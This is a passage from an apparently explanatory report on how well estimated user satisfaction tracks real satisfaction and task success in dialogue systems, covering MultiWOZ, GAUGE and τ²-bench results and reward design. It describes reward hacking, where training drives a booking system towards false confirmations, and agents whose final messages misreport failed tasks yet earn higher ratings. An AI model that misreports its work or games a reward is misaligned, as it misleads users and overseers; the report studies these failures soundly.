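On the original replies, ASAP found more dissatisfied turns than either language model on both corpora, and it was much more precise. On MultiWOZ it flagged 41 turns, 19 of them correctly, while Zephyr flagged 213, 15 of them correctly (7%). Random flagging would be correct 4.7% of the time. The language models' advantage comes entirely from the replies that GPT-4 wrote.

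Skewed training data can explain why BERT never answered "dissatisfied", but not why ASAP found 48% of the dissatisfied turns in the original MultiWOZ data and only 3% in the rewritten data. Recall doesn't depend on how many dissatisfied turns the test contains, so ASAP's recall would have stayed about the same if the added failures had resembled the original ones. Even after the dissatisfied training examples were repeated 20 times, BERT found only 5 of the 40 dissatisfied turns in the original data and 48 of the 524 in the rewritten data.

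### Whether GPT-4's replies favour language models

GPT-4's failures are probably easier for the estimators to recognise. The prompt for GPT-4 described a dissatisfying reply as one in which the system fails to understand or fulfil the request. The prompt for the estimators, Zephyr and Mistral, defined "dissatisfied" in almost the same words, so they had to recognise the same kind of failure that GPT-4 had been told to write. Annotators then removed every rewrite that was not clearly a failure.

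The remaining examples were also easy for people to judge. The two annotators agreed on satisfaction with a kappa of 0.84, compared with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.574 for the original USS ratings. Part of the gap exists because two classes are easier to agree on than five. But the original turns can also be harder to judge, because a MultiWOZ turn rated 2 is often a competent reply from a person playing the system, with a fault that another annotator might not have marked down.

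The wording may also matter. ASAP learned from replies that people had written and may have treated GPT-4's fluent sentences as a sign of satisfaction, while Zephyr and Mistral may handle GPT-4's style well. Zephyr and Mistral did not label everything GPT-4 wrote as unsatisfying. Each correctly classified 18 of the 19 satisfying rewrites on MultiWOZ and all 11 on SGD, which is reassuring but covers only 30 replies.

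A worse flaw in the mixture of original and rewritten replies is that a reply's label can nearly always be guessed from its author. GPT-4 wrote 524 of the 564 dissatisfying replies in the MultiWOZ mixture and only 19 of the 830 satisfying ones. A rule that ignored the user's request and labelled every GPT-4 reply dissatisfying and every other reply satisfying would be right in 1,335 of 1,394 cases (95.8%), much better than any of the estimators. To avoid this, a team could have GPT-4 also rephrase the satisfying replies without changing their content, so that both classes have the same author. The team could also ask people to write the dissatisfying replies or, better, collect real ones from its own system.

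Even at face value, the mixture gives too rosy an idea of how an estimator will work in use, where failures are rarer. If R is the recall for dissatisfied turns, f the share of satisfied turns that the estimator wrongly flags, and p the share of turns that are dissatisfied, then

precision = R·p / (R·p + f·(1 − p))

On the mixture, Zephyr found 85% of the dissatisfied turns and wrongly flagged 24% of the satisfied ones. Because 40% of the turns in the mixture are dissatisfied, 71% of its flags were right. If only 5% were dissatisfied, the same two rates would make only 16% of its flags right. A team can add failures to its test set to measure these rates more reliably, but it should then calculate precision for the share of failures it expects.

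One advantage of rewriting only the last reply is that the two versions of a dialogue share the same topic, length and history, so an estimator that gets both right must be reacting to the reply. On MultiWOZ, among dialogues where Zephyr was right about at least one version, it was right about both in 73%, while ASAP was right about both in 2%. This would be a good test for any estimator if the same writer produced both versions.

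### Other domains and other systems

Leaving a domain out of training is an easy way to check the assumption that an estimator works beyond its training data. Sun and colleagues did this with four of the USS corpora. The table gives their BERT model's recall, averaged over the five ratings, where chance is 0.20.

| Trained on | Tested on SGD | Tested on MultiWOZ | Tested on ReDial | Tested on CCPE |
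|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.261 | 0.249 | 0.254 | 0.223 |
| MultiWOZ | 0.233 | 0.256 | 0.219 | 0.226 |
| ReDial | 0.228 | 0.218 | 0.257 | 0.239 |
| CCPE | 0.216 | 0.213 | 0.219 | 0.232 |

Recall averages 0.25 when the training and test data come from the same corpus and 0.23 when they do not. The drop is small, but recall was only slightly above chance even on the same corpus. When tested on a different corpus, BERT kept slightly more than half of its advantage over chance, and HiGRU, which did best on SGD when it also trained there, kept about 40%. Sun and colleagues think that BERT transfers better because it was pretrained on a large body of general text, and that some corpora transfer well to each other because they are similar. The two film corpora, ReDial and CCPE, fit the second explanation. The model trained on ReDial did slightly better on CCPE than the one trained on CCPE itself,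 which has the fewest dialogues.

As with MultiWOZ, some ratings are so rare that the individual figures are unstable. CCPE has only four turns rated 5, and classifying one more of them correctly raises the average recall by 0.05, more than the gap between the best and worst figures in the table. A useful transfer test needs enough cases in every class, so two or three classes are safer than five when some ratings are this rare.

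Testing an estimator on a new domain also does not show how well it will handle a new system. In much of USS, people played the system, so results from moving between its corpora are weak evidence of how an estimator will perform on a new release of a chatbot. The bus line provides better evidence, since models there lost much of their recall on calls from another year, after the system had changed. The GPT-4 rewrites also happen to test this, because they change only the author of the reply, and ASAP failed on them.

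If turns from one dialogue end up in both the training and the test data, the estimator can recognise the dialogue. Whole dialogues should therefore stay together, and so should all of one user's dialogues if the estimator will have to rate new users. Wang and colleagues deliberately put the same users in both sets, with different kinds of task in each. This tests whether knowledge about a user carries over to a new kind of task. It is the right test if the product will have data on its users, but it doesn't measure how well the estimator rates new ones.

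### Dissatisfaction that users marked themselves

Outside annotators supplied all the labels in USS. Testing whether a conversation shows what its user felt requires labels from the user, such as those in the ChatGPT dialogues that Saito and colleagues used. If a user had marked a reply as dissatisfying, they labelled the user's next message as dissatisfied, which gave 147 such messages out of 824. The next table gives the area under the precision–recall curve for three kinds of input, with chance at 17.8%.

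| Detector | ChatGPT's reply only | User's next message only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small, trained | 32.0% | 33.1% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5.1, no examples | 20.3% | 25.9% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.1, two examples | 18.9% | 26.1% | 20.7% |

A detector at GPT-5.1's level has limited use. For example, if a detector catches half of the dissatisfied messages and a third of its flags are correct, its area under the precision-recall curve is 0.5 × 0.33 + 0.5 × 0.178, or about 26%. The second term covers the messages it did not flag, which it cannot rank. GPT-5.1 may be somewhat better than its score suggests, because its prompt asked only for a yes or a no, and a graded score would have let it rank the most obvious complaints first.

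BERT-small did almost as well from the reply the user was reacting to as from the reaction itself. It may have learned what kind of reply annoys people. It may also have recognised dialogues from its training data, the leak mentioned earlier. The researchers argue that each example includes at most one earlier message, which limits the leak but doesn't stop it.

Even people often find the dissatisfied messages hard to recognise. One user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick and marked the reply as dissatisfying, although it gave ten. Their next message was "5 more", which Alibaba's rubric for BoRP would probably score 4 as a related follow-up. Another user, writing in Japanese, corrected ChatGPT about which broadcast of a television drama they meant, which looks like a complaint, but had not marked the reply.

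These results also exclude users who left immediately after the dissatisfying reply. Saito and colleagues removed 50 of 157 English dialogues, almost a third, because there was no next message to analyse. A detector that depends on the user's reaction would miss all of these cases, and the 33% does not count those misses.

The signal seems to differ between languages. On 20 Polish and 26 Japanese dialogues, a detector of unusual messages did only slightly better than chance with the user's message alone, and it improved when it also had ChatGPT's reply. In English, the same method improved most when it had the user's previous message. The samples are too small to show whether language causes the difference, but a detector tested in English may not work in other languages.

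### LLM judges against users' ratings

LLM judges can evaluate the whole conversation, so they do not depend on a user's reaction. Researchers who have compared the judges' scores with users' own ratings have usually found a weak match.

The recorded chats between strangers provide a large test, although no dialogue system took part. Both speakers in each of 1,636 conversations answered survey questions about how enjoyable and successful it was, and Züfle and colleagues compared a score based on these answers with LLM judges' ratings. The highest rank correlation was 0.32. The judge with that correlation chose the more successful conversation 93.6% of the time when one came from the 91 best and the other from the 35 worst. On more ordinary pairs it was right only 66.3% of the time, while choosing the longer conversation was right 61.3% of the time. About 92% of the conversations lie between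 the two extremes, so a test made of very good and very bad conversations is weak evidence of how well a judge will handle typical ones.

Giving judge models two conversations at once had no clear advantage, and two of the models chose whichever conversation came first about 90% of the time. Teams that compare conversations in pairs should present each pair in both orders and count only the choices that stay the same.

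Different judges also use the scale differently, and this is easier to correct. Züfle and colleagues rate a fixed set of 32 conversations with both people and the new judge, then convert the judge's score c to

t(c) = μ_h + (σ_h / σ_m)·(c − μ_m)

where μ_h and σ_h are the mean and standard deviation of the human scores, and μ_m and σ_m those of the judge. For example, if people average 7 with a standard deviation of 1 and the judge averages 5 with a standard deviation of 2, the judge's 9 becomes 7 + 0.5 × 4 = 9, but its 5 becomes 7. With conversions fitted on the chats between strangers, the judges' scores for the flight conversations became much more alike. The conversion never changes the order of the conversations, however, so it cannot raise a rank correlation of 0.32. Several judges that agree after such a correction may simply be wrong in the same way.

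*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on a tool that writes research reports for individual scientists. The tool infers a user's profile from papers they choose, proposes ways to adapt the report, and writes it. In 90-minute interviews, 21 computer scientists rated its work and were satisfied 73% of the time. They complained, among other things, that profiles overstated their knowledge and that proposals were too narrow.

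The researchers then tried to predict these ratings with four LLM judges. For each item that a user disliked, the test included two that the same user liked, one chosen at random and one closest to it in style, so always answering "liked" would be right two thirds of the time. The judges received the same papers and other context as the users, along with a definition of the relevant fault and six rated examples. None did significantly better than always answering "liked". Giving them fewer examples or asking directly whether the user would be satisfied did not help.

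This test is harder than everyday use, because the researchers chose half of the liked items for their resemblance to the disliked ones. It also covers parts of a document rather than turns of a conversation. In the same paper, an LLM judge also checked facts, such as whether the cited papers supported a statement about the user, and agreed with a person in 82% to 97% of cases, depending on the question. Even allowing for the test's limits, LLM judges seem much better at checking facts than at predicting whether a particular reader will like a text.

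The judges may mainly lack information about the user. In the study of Chinese planning conversations, a summary of each user's past ratings more than doubled the judges' rank correlation with users' ratings. Training on other people's ratings did not make up for this. Two BERT models that Wang and colleagues trained had rank correlations of 0.02 and 0.06, and both were worse at finding dissatisfied turns than simply flagging every turn. On a second collection, where users rated whole sessions, the best method reached a linear correlation of only 0.28.

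Some of the gain from giving an estimator information about the user comes from learning how generously that user rates. Suppose one user rates three replies 5, 5 and 4, and another rates three replies 3, 3 and 2. An estimator that always outputs 5 for the first user and 3 for the second has a correlation of 0.90 with these ratings, although it cannot distinguish either user's good replies from their bad ones. To detect this, Wang and colleagues define a version of their measures that subtracts each user's average from both the ratings and the estimates. In the example, every estimate becomes 0, so the estimates no longer vary and cannot correlate with the ratings. Any team that tests an estimator with information about individual users should report this version too.

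*Clarify User Expertise* (2026) reports much better agreement. An LLM evaluator scored conversations on factual accuracy, comprehensibility and user satisfaction, and its agreement with people ranged from 0.74 to 0.85. But its scores were compared with the combined scores of several human raters per conversation, not with one user's own rating. The agreement statistic, Gwet's AC2, can also be high when raters agree only by chance. It corrects for chance like kappa, but the correction is based on the assumption that raters only occasionally guess, so it is small when most ratings are the same. The two random raters in the earlier kappa example, who each mark 90% of conversations as satisfactory and agree on 82%, have a kappa of 0. Under Gwet's method, their chance agreement is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so their coefficient is (0.82 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.78. Agreement of 0.74 to 0.85 is therefore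 impressive if people's ratings varied a good deal, but not if they were nearly all high.

### Sentiment in developers' prompts

If users seldom rate replies but sometimes complain in passing, a team can classify the sentiment of their messages. Nam and colleagues did this with messages that Google developers had sent to their coding assistant. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, to classify every message after the first in each conversation on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. The model initially misclassified pasted error logs as anger, so they used a second prompt to separate the developer's own words from the log and classified only the developer's words.

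About 7% of all turns were classified as negative and 1% as positive. That is more than 13 times as many turns as had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then checked the classification in three ways.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the developer's own thumbs | A significant association, based on 32 turns |
| Agreement with labels by two of the researchers | 75% overall, 85% for negative and 69% for positive turns |
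| Whether developers with more positive prompts kept using the tool | A correlation of 0.15 |

Only the comparison with users' thumbs checks the estimator against their own ratings. The reported chi-square of 7.98 for 32 turns corresponds to a respectable correlation of about 0.5, but these turns are probably the easiest cases, because they came from people who both pressed a button and wrote something emotional. The correlation of 0.15 means that sentiment accounts for about 2% of the variation in whether developers came back, and the researchers call it low.

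*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports that openly frustrated messages, such as "thats still wrong", were among the strongest signs that a student would not keep using ChatGPT. Sentiment is therefore a reasonable way to find conversations worth reading, as Nam and colleagues propose. But it is a poor way to estimate how many users are satisfied, because it gives no signal for about 92% of turns, and neutral wording is compatible with any level of satisfaction.

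### When estimates follow users' ratings

Estimates have followed users' ratings best when the conversation itself showed whether the task succeeded, most clearly with Alexa commands. Averaged estimates also do well, as with GPT-4o's ratings of nine assistants, partly because errors about individual users cancel out and partly because those assistants differed a lot in quality. An open complaint is good evidence of dissatisfaction in almost any setting.

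The match between estimated and actual satisfaction is poor for single conversations of middling quality, for users who leave without comment, and for tasks where satisfaction depends on taste or on knowledge the user never mentions. It is also poor, or at least unproven, for domains and systems outside the training data. Better models will probably improve the match where the estimator misreads evidence in the text. They will not help with a guest who books elsewhere without saying anything, unless the estimator also receives data on what the guest did.

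A team can find out which case it is in only by collecting ratings from its own users. With 40 dissatisfied cases, as in the MultiWOZ test set, an estimator with a measured recall of 50% could easily have a true recall of 35% or 65%. Narrowing that range to 10 points either way takes about 96 dissatisfied cases. If 5% of conversations are dissatisfying, the team needs about 1,900 rated conversations, and if 1% of users volunteer a rating, it needs 190,000 conversations in total. Volunteers may also differ from other users, so it is better to ask a random sample and follow up with those who don't answer.

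A team can sample more efficiently by using the estimator to choose whose ratings to request. Suppose the estimator flags 1,000 of 10,000 conversations as dissatisfied, and the team obtains 200 ratings from the flagged group and 200 from the rest. If 80 of the flagged users and 6 of the others were dissatisfied, the team can estimate that there were about 400 dissatisfied users in the flagged group and 270 among the other 9,000. Precision is then 40% and recall is 400 / 670, or 60%. The recall estimate depends most on the 6 dissatisfied users in the unflagged sample. With 3 it would have been 75%, and with 10 it would have been 47%. The team should therefore send most of its further requests to users whose conversations were not flagged.

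## Choosing between systems by estimated satisfaction

A team with two versions of a dialogue system usually wants to score each and release the one that scores higher. An estimator that matched users' ratings perfectly would show which version users prefer, but it would show which does its job better only if a satisfied user is evidence of a good system, the first of the five assumptions. When a task has an outcome that researchers can check, they can test that assumption by comparing the ratings with a record of what the system did.

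### The same words, with and without a booking

Suppose the hotel tries two booking systems, X and Y, and the guest has the same conversation with both, down to the last word.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Last message | "The room is booked for Friday." | "The room is booked for Friday." |
| Request to the reservations database | Book a room for Friday | None |
| Bookings for Friday | One | None |
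| Task success | Yes | No |
| Rating by an estimator that reads the conversation | 4 | 4 |

The estimator must rate X and Y equally because it receives the same input for both. A better model or more training data would not change this. The guest will also be equally pleased with both until Friday. Identical conversations are an extreme case, though. Many failures do show in the text, and the practical question is how often they don't.

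### The GAUGE audit

Bodhwani and colleagues at Amazon measured this in GAUGE. They used the shop and airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, where a program again checks the final database. They tested 13 models from six companies, most at two temperatures (a setting for how much a model's output varies), which gave 25 configurations and 3,691 conversations with a usable result.

There are two LLM judges, the shopper and the supervisor. Only the supervisor is given the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls, which are its requests to look up or change records. A panel of three people rated 150 conversations on a scale of 1 to 7, reading only the messages and not knowing whether the task had succeeded. A rating of 5 or more counts as satisfied.

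The two LLM judges look like excellent estimators when tested against outside raters. Their ratings had rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.83 with those of three people, about as high as the correlation between the people (0.85), who agreed well with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79).

But the human panel's ratings had no useful relation to success. The panel was satisfied with 27% of the failed conversations (23 of 86) and 27% of the successful ones (17 of 64). The AUC for telling successes from failures by the panel's ratings was 0.44, slightly below chance. The panel also rated respect, clarity, helpfulness and whether they would return, and none of these ratings correlated with success beyond 0.17 in either direction.

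The next table compares the panel with the two judges, both run on Claude Opus 4.8.

| Rater | Conversations | Failure rate when satisfied | Failure rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | Panel's 150 | 57.5% | 57.3% |
| Shopper judge | Panel's 150 | 59.5% | 57.3% |
| Supervisor judge | Panel's 150 | 47.6% | 57.3% |
| Shopper judge | All 25 configurations | 32.7% | 40.2% |
| Supervisor judge | All 25 configurations | 20.0% | 40.2% |

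Access to the tool calls and the goal clearly helps. Across the 25 configurations, the supervisor judge had an AUC of 0.73 and the shopper judge 0.49. The panel's 0.44 comes from a different set of conversations, so it is fairer to compare the two judges with each other. On the panel's sample, the supervisor judge improved on the overall failure rate by only about 10 points.

A judge that can see the tool calls may still miss a failure. In one conversation, a customer asked a shop to change all his pending T-shirt orders to a purple V-neck. The agent reported that it had made both changes, and the customer left satisfied. However, the agent had made only 12 of the 13 correct tool calls, so one pending order remained unchanged. The panel gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7, and both judges gave it 7.

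### How far the 57.5% depends on the sample

The 57.5% failure rate among satisfied customers depends on how often the system fails overall, so it doesn't generalize to other systems. If people are equally likely to be satisfied with failed and successful conversations, the failure rate among satisfied customers equals the rate among all customers. For a system that fails 5% of the time, it would be 5%. Bodhwani and colleagues also test the rate against a ceiling of 20% and get a tiny p-value, but with an overall failure rate of 57%, random satisfaction ratings would also give a rate above 20%. The important result is that 57.5% is almost the same as 57.3%. But with only 40 satisfied conversations, the true value of the first figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 42% and 73%, so the sample can't rule out that satisfied conversations fail somewhat less often.

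The sample was also unusual. Bodhwani and colleagues report the panel's averages for 12 configurations of a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 150 conversations seem to come from a second experiment, not the 25 configurations. They deliberately weakened four of the 12, for example by limiting the length of the agent's messages or the number of steps it could take. These four completed 5% of their tasks, and the other eight completed 65%.

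The panel gave three of the four crippled configurations average ratings of 2.7 to 3.1, compared with 4.2 for the eight working ones. The fourth stopped after six steps and completed nothing, but still averaged 4.6. A reader sees a helpful conversation that ends early, while a real customer would notice that the chat had stopped before anything was done. Conversations cut short made up only 3.5% of failures among the 25 configurations, so the panel saw far more of them than a typical team would.

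The panel's ratings of the working agents are more puzzling, because it probably liked their failed conversations more than their successful ones. The crippled agents nearly always failed and got lower ratings on average, which should produce a positive correlation between satisfaction and success, but the overall correlation was slightly negative (−0.15). One possible reason is that the right outcome in these benchmarks is sometimes a refusal, which annoys the customer. An agent that grants a refund the policy forbids fails the task but pleases the customer. GAUGE does not test this explanation. If it is right, part of the gap between satisfaction and success reflects a conflict between what the customer wants and what the company wants, and a team has to decide which of them the system should serve.

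The instructions to the panel probably also weakened the link. Raters were told to judge the feeling of being served and warned that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. This is a reasonable way to measure experience, but it requires raters to set aside some of what would make them dissatisfied.

The record of success also contains errors. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 112 τ²-bench results. The experts judged that the program had wrongly failed eight conversations and wrongly passed three. In one of the eight, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the program required $1,628, which included flights the customer was cancelling. If the program wrongly failed the same share of the panel's conversations, the true failure rate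 would be about 50% both among satisfied conversations and overall. Correcting such errors would therefore change the headline number without making satisfaction informative.

### Do the people in the conversation do better?

Outside readers can misjudge how a customer felt, but the gap seems to remain when customers rate the conversations themselves. As described earlier, the 451 people who played τ-bench's customers considered most of the failed conversations successful. Zhou and colleagues also found that participants' ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and other aspects of quality were nearly the same whether the task had passed or failed the database check. These participants were acting, however, so real customers might rate the conversations differently.

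A similar problem arises when pupils learn maths from a chatbot. GAUGE checked the answers in 50 of the conversations that Dou and colleagues collected, and 12 of the 31 that users rated 8 or higher had wrong answers (38.7%). In one, the problem was how many passes 11 players make if each passes to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out that each player makes 30 passes, but then gave a total of 165 instead of 330 and congratulated the pupil. The pupil rated the tutor 10 out of 10, while the supervisor judge gave it 1 out of 7. The conversation contained everything needed to find the error, but the error is hard to spot for someone who needs a tutor. The 38.7% alone doesn't show that satisfaction was uninformative here, since that depends on how many of the other 19 conversations had wrong answers.

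### Failures that users can see

Satisfaction does depend on failures that are visible in the conversation. Before building the USS dataset, Sun and colleagues asked their 12 experts to explain their ratings of online-shopping dialogues. The experts attributed 36% of their "very dissatisfying" ratings to the system not understanding what the customer needed. They attributed 43% to the customer not accepting the answer, typically because the system understood the problem but offered no proper solution. They also blamed unprofessional or slow replies for 64% of bad experiences, so the reasons evidently overlap.

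Most of these reasons concern whether the system helped, which supports the assumption that satisfaction is a sign of quality. But the experts read only the dialogues and did not check what happened to the orders, so their reasons could not include a promised refund that was never paid.

*PersonaCUABench* found that simulated users' ratings matched task success more closely once the users saw what the agent had changed. In this test of nine web agents, they rated each task when the agent finished and, for tasks that change a website, again after seeing the changes. Before seeing the changes, they believed that 56% of the failed tasks were done, and afterwards 27%. The AUC for telling successful tasks from failed ones by their ratings rose from 0.62 to 0.76. In some of the tasks counted as failures, the agent had correctly stopped at a draft, as noted earlier, but in a smaller group of failed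 tasks that excludes those stops, the average rating still fell from 3.25 to 2.42 out of 5.

In the same test, users initially rated an agent that failed a task higher on average when its final message misreported the outcome (3.47) than when the message was accurate (3.13). A team that collects ratings as soon as the conversation ends therefore risks preferring the system that hides its failures better. An airline or a hotel could ask for ratings again after the trip.

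The best evidence for choosing between systems by satisfaction comes from real users' ratings of voice assistants. Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, had people talk to one of seven assistants for ten minutes and then rate it from 1 to 6. In 284 of the conversations, the assistant had to use tools, for example to book a meeting, and the researchers could check how many steps it completed.

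| Assistant | Steps completed | Satisfaction (1–6) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio | 67.7% | 4.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini with separate speech software | 64.1% | 4.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.2% | 4.43 |
| GPT-4o-mini-audio | 55.7% | 3.52 |
| Voxtral Small | 44.0% | 3.03 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 36.6% | 3.73 |
| Ultravox | 30.1% | 2.50 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.87. With only seven assistants, the true value could be as low as about 0.35, but the result fits the idea that people notice when an assistant can't do a task such as booking a meeting. In an exception that matters when choosing a system, GPT-4o-mini-audio completed 19 percentage points more of its steps than Qwen3-Omni but did not satisfy users any better, perhaps because its voice often changed or broke up. Users complained about a robotic style (42.8%) more often than about failed tasks (23.7%).

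### Ranking systems that differ a lot

Satisfaction scores can rank systems reasonably well even if they cannot identify which conversations failed. In GAUGE, the supervisor judge's average scores ranked the 25 configurations in nearly the same order as their success rates did, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Bodhwani and colleagues repeated the test with a different model playing the customer and got 0.93. The shopper judge's averages also rank the configurations well, and their correlation with success, calculated from the published averages, is about 0.84.

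The success rates ranged from 28% to 87%, and weak models tend to be worse both at completing tasks and at conversation. Over a range this wide, satisfaction and success can rise together without one being a measure of the other. The exceptions are large:

| Configuration | Tasks completed | Shopper judge (1–7) | Supervisor judge (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 2.71 | 2.18 |
| Qwen3-32B, higher temperature | 37% | 5.60 | 2.54 |
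| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 5.56 | 5.62 |
| Opus 4.6, higher temperature | 87% | 5.97 | 5.00 |

A team choosing by the shopper judge would consider Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.4 equally good, although GPT-5.4 completes twice as many tasks. It would also consider Llama far worse than Qwen3-32B, although the two complete about the same number. The invented PARADISE example posed the same choice, because the agent with lower task success had higher satisfaction.

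### Ranking systems that are nearly equal

Teams usually choose between systems of similar quality, such as this month's version and last month's. Bodhwani and colleagues looked at the 87 pairs of configurations whose success rates differed by less than 10 points. The supervisor judge preferred the configuration with the lower success rate in 27 of these pairs (31%), compared with about 1% of the pairs that were further apart. For pairs less than 5 points apart, it chose wrongly 45% of the time, which is close to chance.

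The 31% has a 95% interval from 12% to 50%, and part of it comes from noise in the measured success rates rather than from the judge. Each configuration had about 150 conversations, so most of the measured rates have a standard error of 3 to 4 points, and the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 5. If two configurations measure 5 points apart, there is roughly a one in six chance that their true order is the reverse. Even a judge that ranked configurations by their true success rates would therefore sometimes disagree with the measured ranking.

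The number of conversations needed to separate two close systems grows quickly as the gap shrinks. If their success rates are p₁ and p₂, a test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level when each system has about

n = 7.84 · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

conversations. Separating 75% from 85% takes about 250 conversations per system, and separating 80% from 85% takes about 900. Giving both systems the same tasks usually reduces these numbers.

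A single small test can be very misleading. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same agent 23 times on the same 95 tasks of another benchmark, using an LLM to judge which tasks succeeded. The agent's score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. People's preferences are noisy too. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, the two annotators agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance (κ = 0.19).

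Using more judges does not solve the problem. In GAUGE, averaging four judges also produced 27 errors in the 87 close pairs, because the judges made similar mistakes. Letting the judge decline to choose when the gap between its scores could be due to chance did help. It then ranked between a third and a half of the close pairs and was wrong about 15% of the time.

Two biases are large enough to decide a close comparison. An Opus 4.8 judge favoured Claude agents, which come from the same company, by 0.75 of a point out of 7 relative to a GPT-5.5 judge. A team should therefore use at least one judge from a company that made neither candidate. The simulated customer's personality also affects the scores. Agents succeeded equally often with anxious customers and with hard-bargaining ones (38%), but the shopper judge's satisfaction scores for the two differed by 1.2 points. Both versions therefore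 need the same mix of customers, because a version that gets more of the easily pleased ones will score higher even if it is no better.

### When to report satisfaction, task success or both

Bodhwani and colleagues recommend certifying a system on both measures and never releasing one on satisfaction alone. This is right for customer service, but some conversations have no outcome to check, so how to choose between systems depends on who can see whether they did their job.

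| Situation | Example | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can check the outcome, but the user can't see it or judge it in time | Hotel booking, refund, maths tutoring | Both, with task success deciding |
| The user sees the outcome at once and is the best judge of it | Playing a song, recommending a film | Satisfaction, with success checked on a sample |
| The conversation has no outcome to check | Open-ended chat | Satisfaction only, with no claim about success |

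A team that reports both satisfaction and task success should also give the failure rate for all conversations and for those that satisfied the user. If 20% of all conversations fail and 19% of the satisfying ones do, satisfaction measures only how pleasant the system is. If only 4% of the satisfying ones fail, a user's satisfaction is good evidence that the task succeeded.

Even if task success comes first, satisfaction can decide between two systems that are about equally successful. The team should fix in advance how much success it would give up for a more pleasant system. Suppose a hotel sets this limit at 5 percentage points and tests each system on 900 conversations. System X books the right room 83% of the time and Y 82%, so the true difference is probably between 2.5 points in Y's favour and 4.5 in X's. Even the largest advantage for X in that range is within the limit, so the hotel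 can choose Y if guests like it better. If Y booked the right room only 70% of the time, the hotel should choose X, however much guests enjoyed talking to Y.

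## Training a dialogue system on estimated satisfaction

A team training a dialogue system can use the estimator's score thousands of times to change the system, while a team choosing between two finished systems uses it once. Training is therefore the hardest test of the fifth assumption, that a score keeps its meaning once developers optimise for it.

### From an estimate to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned high rewards. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy. If the reward is estimated satisfaction, the system holds a conversation, the estimator scores the conversation, and the training program adjusts the policy to make responses like those in high-scoring conversations more likely.

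Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues, in *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning*, use this reward for a dialogue of T turns with a final Interaction Quality estimate of iq:

R = 5·(iq − 1) − T

The usual alternative reward is 20 points for task success, minus T. If the hotel system books the Friday room in two turns and the estimator gives the dialogue a 4, the satisfaction reward is 13 and the success reward is 18. If the system only claims to have booked the room, the satisfaction reward is still 13, but the success reward is −2. The advantage of the satisfaction reward is that it doesn't require knowing what the user wanted, which is seldom recorded for live calls.

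Explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-up, comes from the user, while estimated satisfaction is a model's prediction. Training often combines the two, because the system keeps writing new replies that no user has rated. Developers usually train a model on past feedback to predict how users would rate these replies, then use its predictions as the reward. This reward can fail because the predictions don't match what users would say, or because users approve of something that isn't good for them. Explicit feedback has only the second problem, so evidence of that problem in training on explicit feedback also applies to estimated satisfaction.

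### How a small error grows

Suppose a booking system gives honest replies 99% of the time and falsely confirms a booking 1% of the time. The estimator and guests both rate honest replies 3.5. The estimator rates false confirmations 4.5, but guests who arrive to find no room rate them 1. The estimator's average error is 0.01 × 3.5 = 0.035 points, which few validation tests would detect.

Suppose each round of training multiplies the probability of a reply by e^score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. False confirmations score one point more than honest replies, so each round multiplies their probability relative to honest replies by about 2.7.

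| Training rounds | False confirmations | Average estimated rating | Average rating by guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3.51 | 3.48 |
| 3 | 17% | 3.67 | 3.08 |
| 5 | 60% | 4.10 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 97% | 4.47 | 1.08 |

The estimator is the same in every row, but training moves the system towards replies that the estimator overrates, which researchers call reward hacking. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that optimising an imperfect stand-in often makes worse real performance inevitable.

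A common protection is to penalise the system for drifting from its original behaviour. Hu and colleagues subtract β·ln(π/p) from the reward, where p is the original probability of a reply, π is its new probability and β is the strength of the penalty. In the hotel example, training with this penalty converges to the reply probabilities the table would show after 1/β rounds. False confirmations make up 3% of replies with β = 1 and 60% with β = 0.2. The penalty also limits any real improvement.

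### Rewards from an Interaction Quality estimator

Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues trained a support vector machine on 200 rated Pittsburgh bus calls, using 16 log measurements that do not depend on the topic. They used its satisfaction estimates to train systems in six other domains, including hotels, restaurants and laptops. Each system had 1,000 training conversations and 100 test conversations with an agenda-based user simulator. To imitate poor speech recognition, they added errors to 0%, 15% or 30% of the simulated user's input.

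Ultes (2020), in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*, repeated the experiment in five domains with a neural network as the estimator. The table gives averages over the domains. The two experiments had different baselines, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Estimator | Input errors | Success, trained on task success | Success, trained on estimate | Estimated satisfaction, trained on task success | Estimated satisfaction, trained on estimate |
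|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0% | 93.2% | 92.5% | 3.11 | 3.42 |
| Support vector machine | 15% | 73.0% | 70.7% | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| Support vector machine | 30% | 59.5% | 55.2% | 2.47 | 2.87 |
| BiLSTM | 0% | 98% | 98% | 3.31 | 3.48 |
| BiLSTM | 15% | 92% | 91% | 3.02 | 3.20 |
| BiLSTM | 30% | 83% | 82% | 2.78 | 2.97 |

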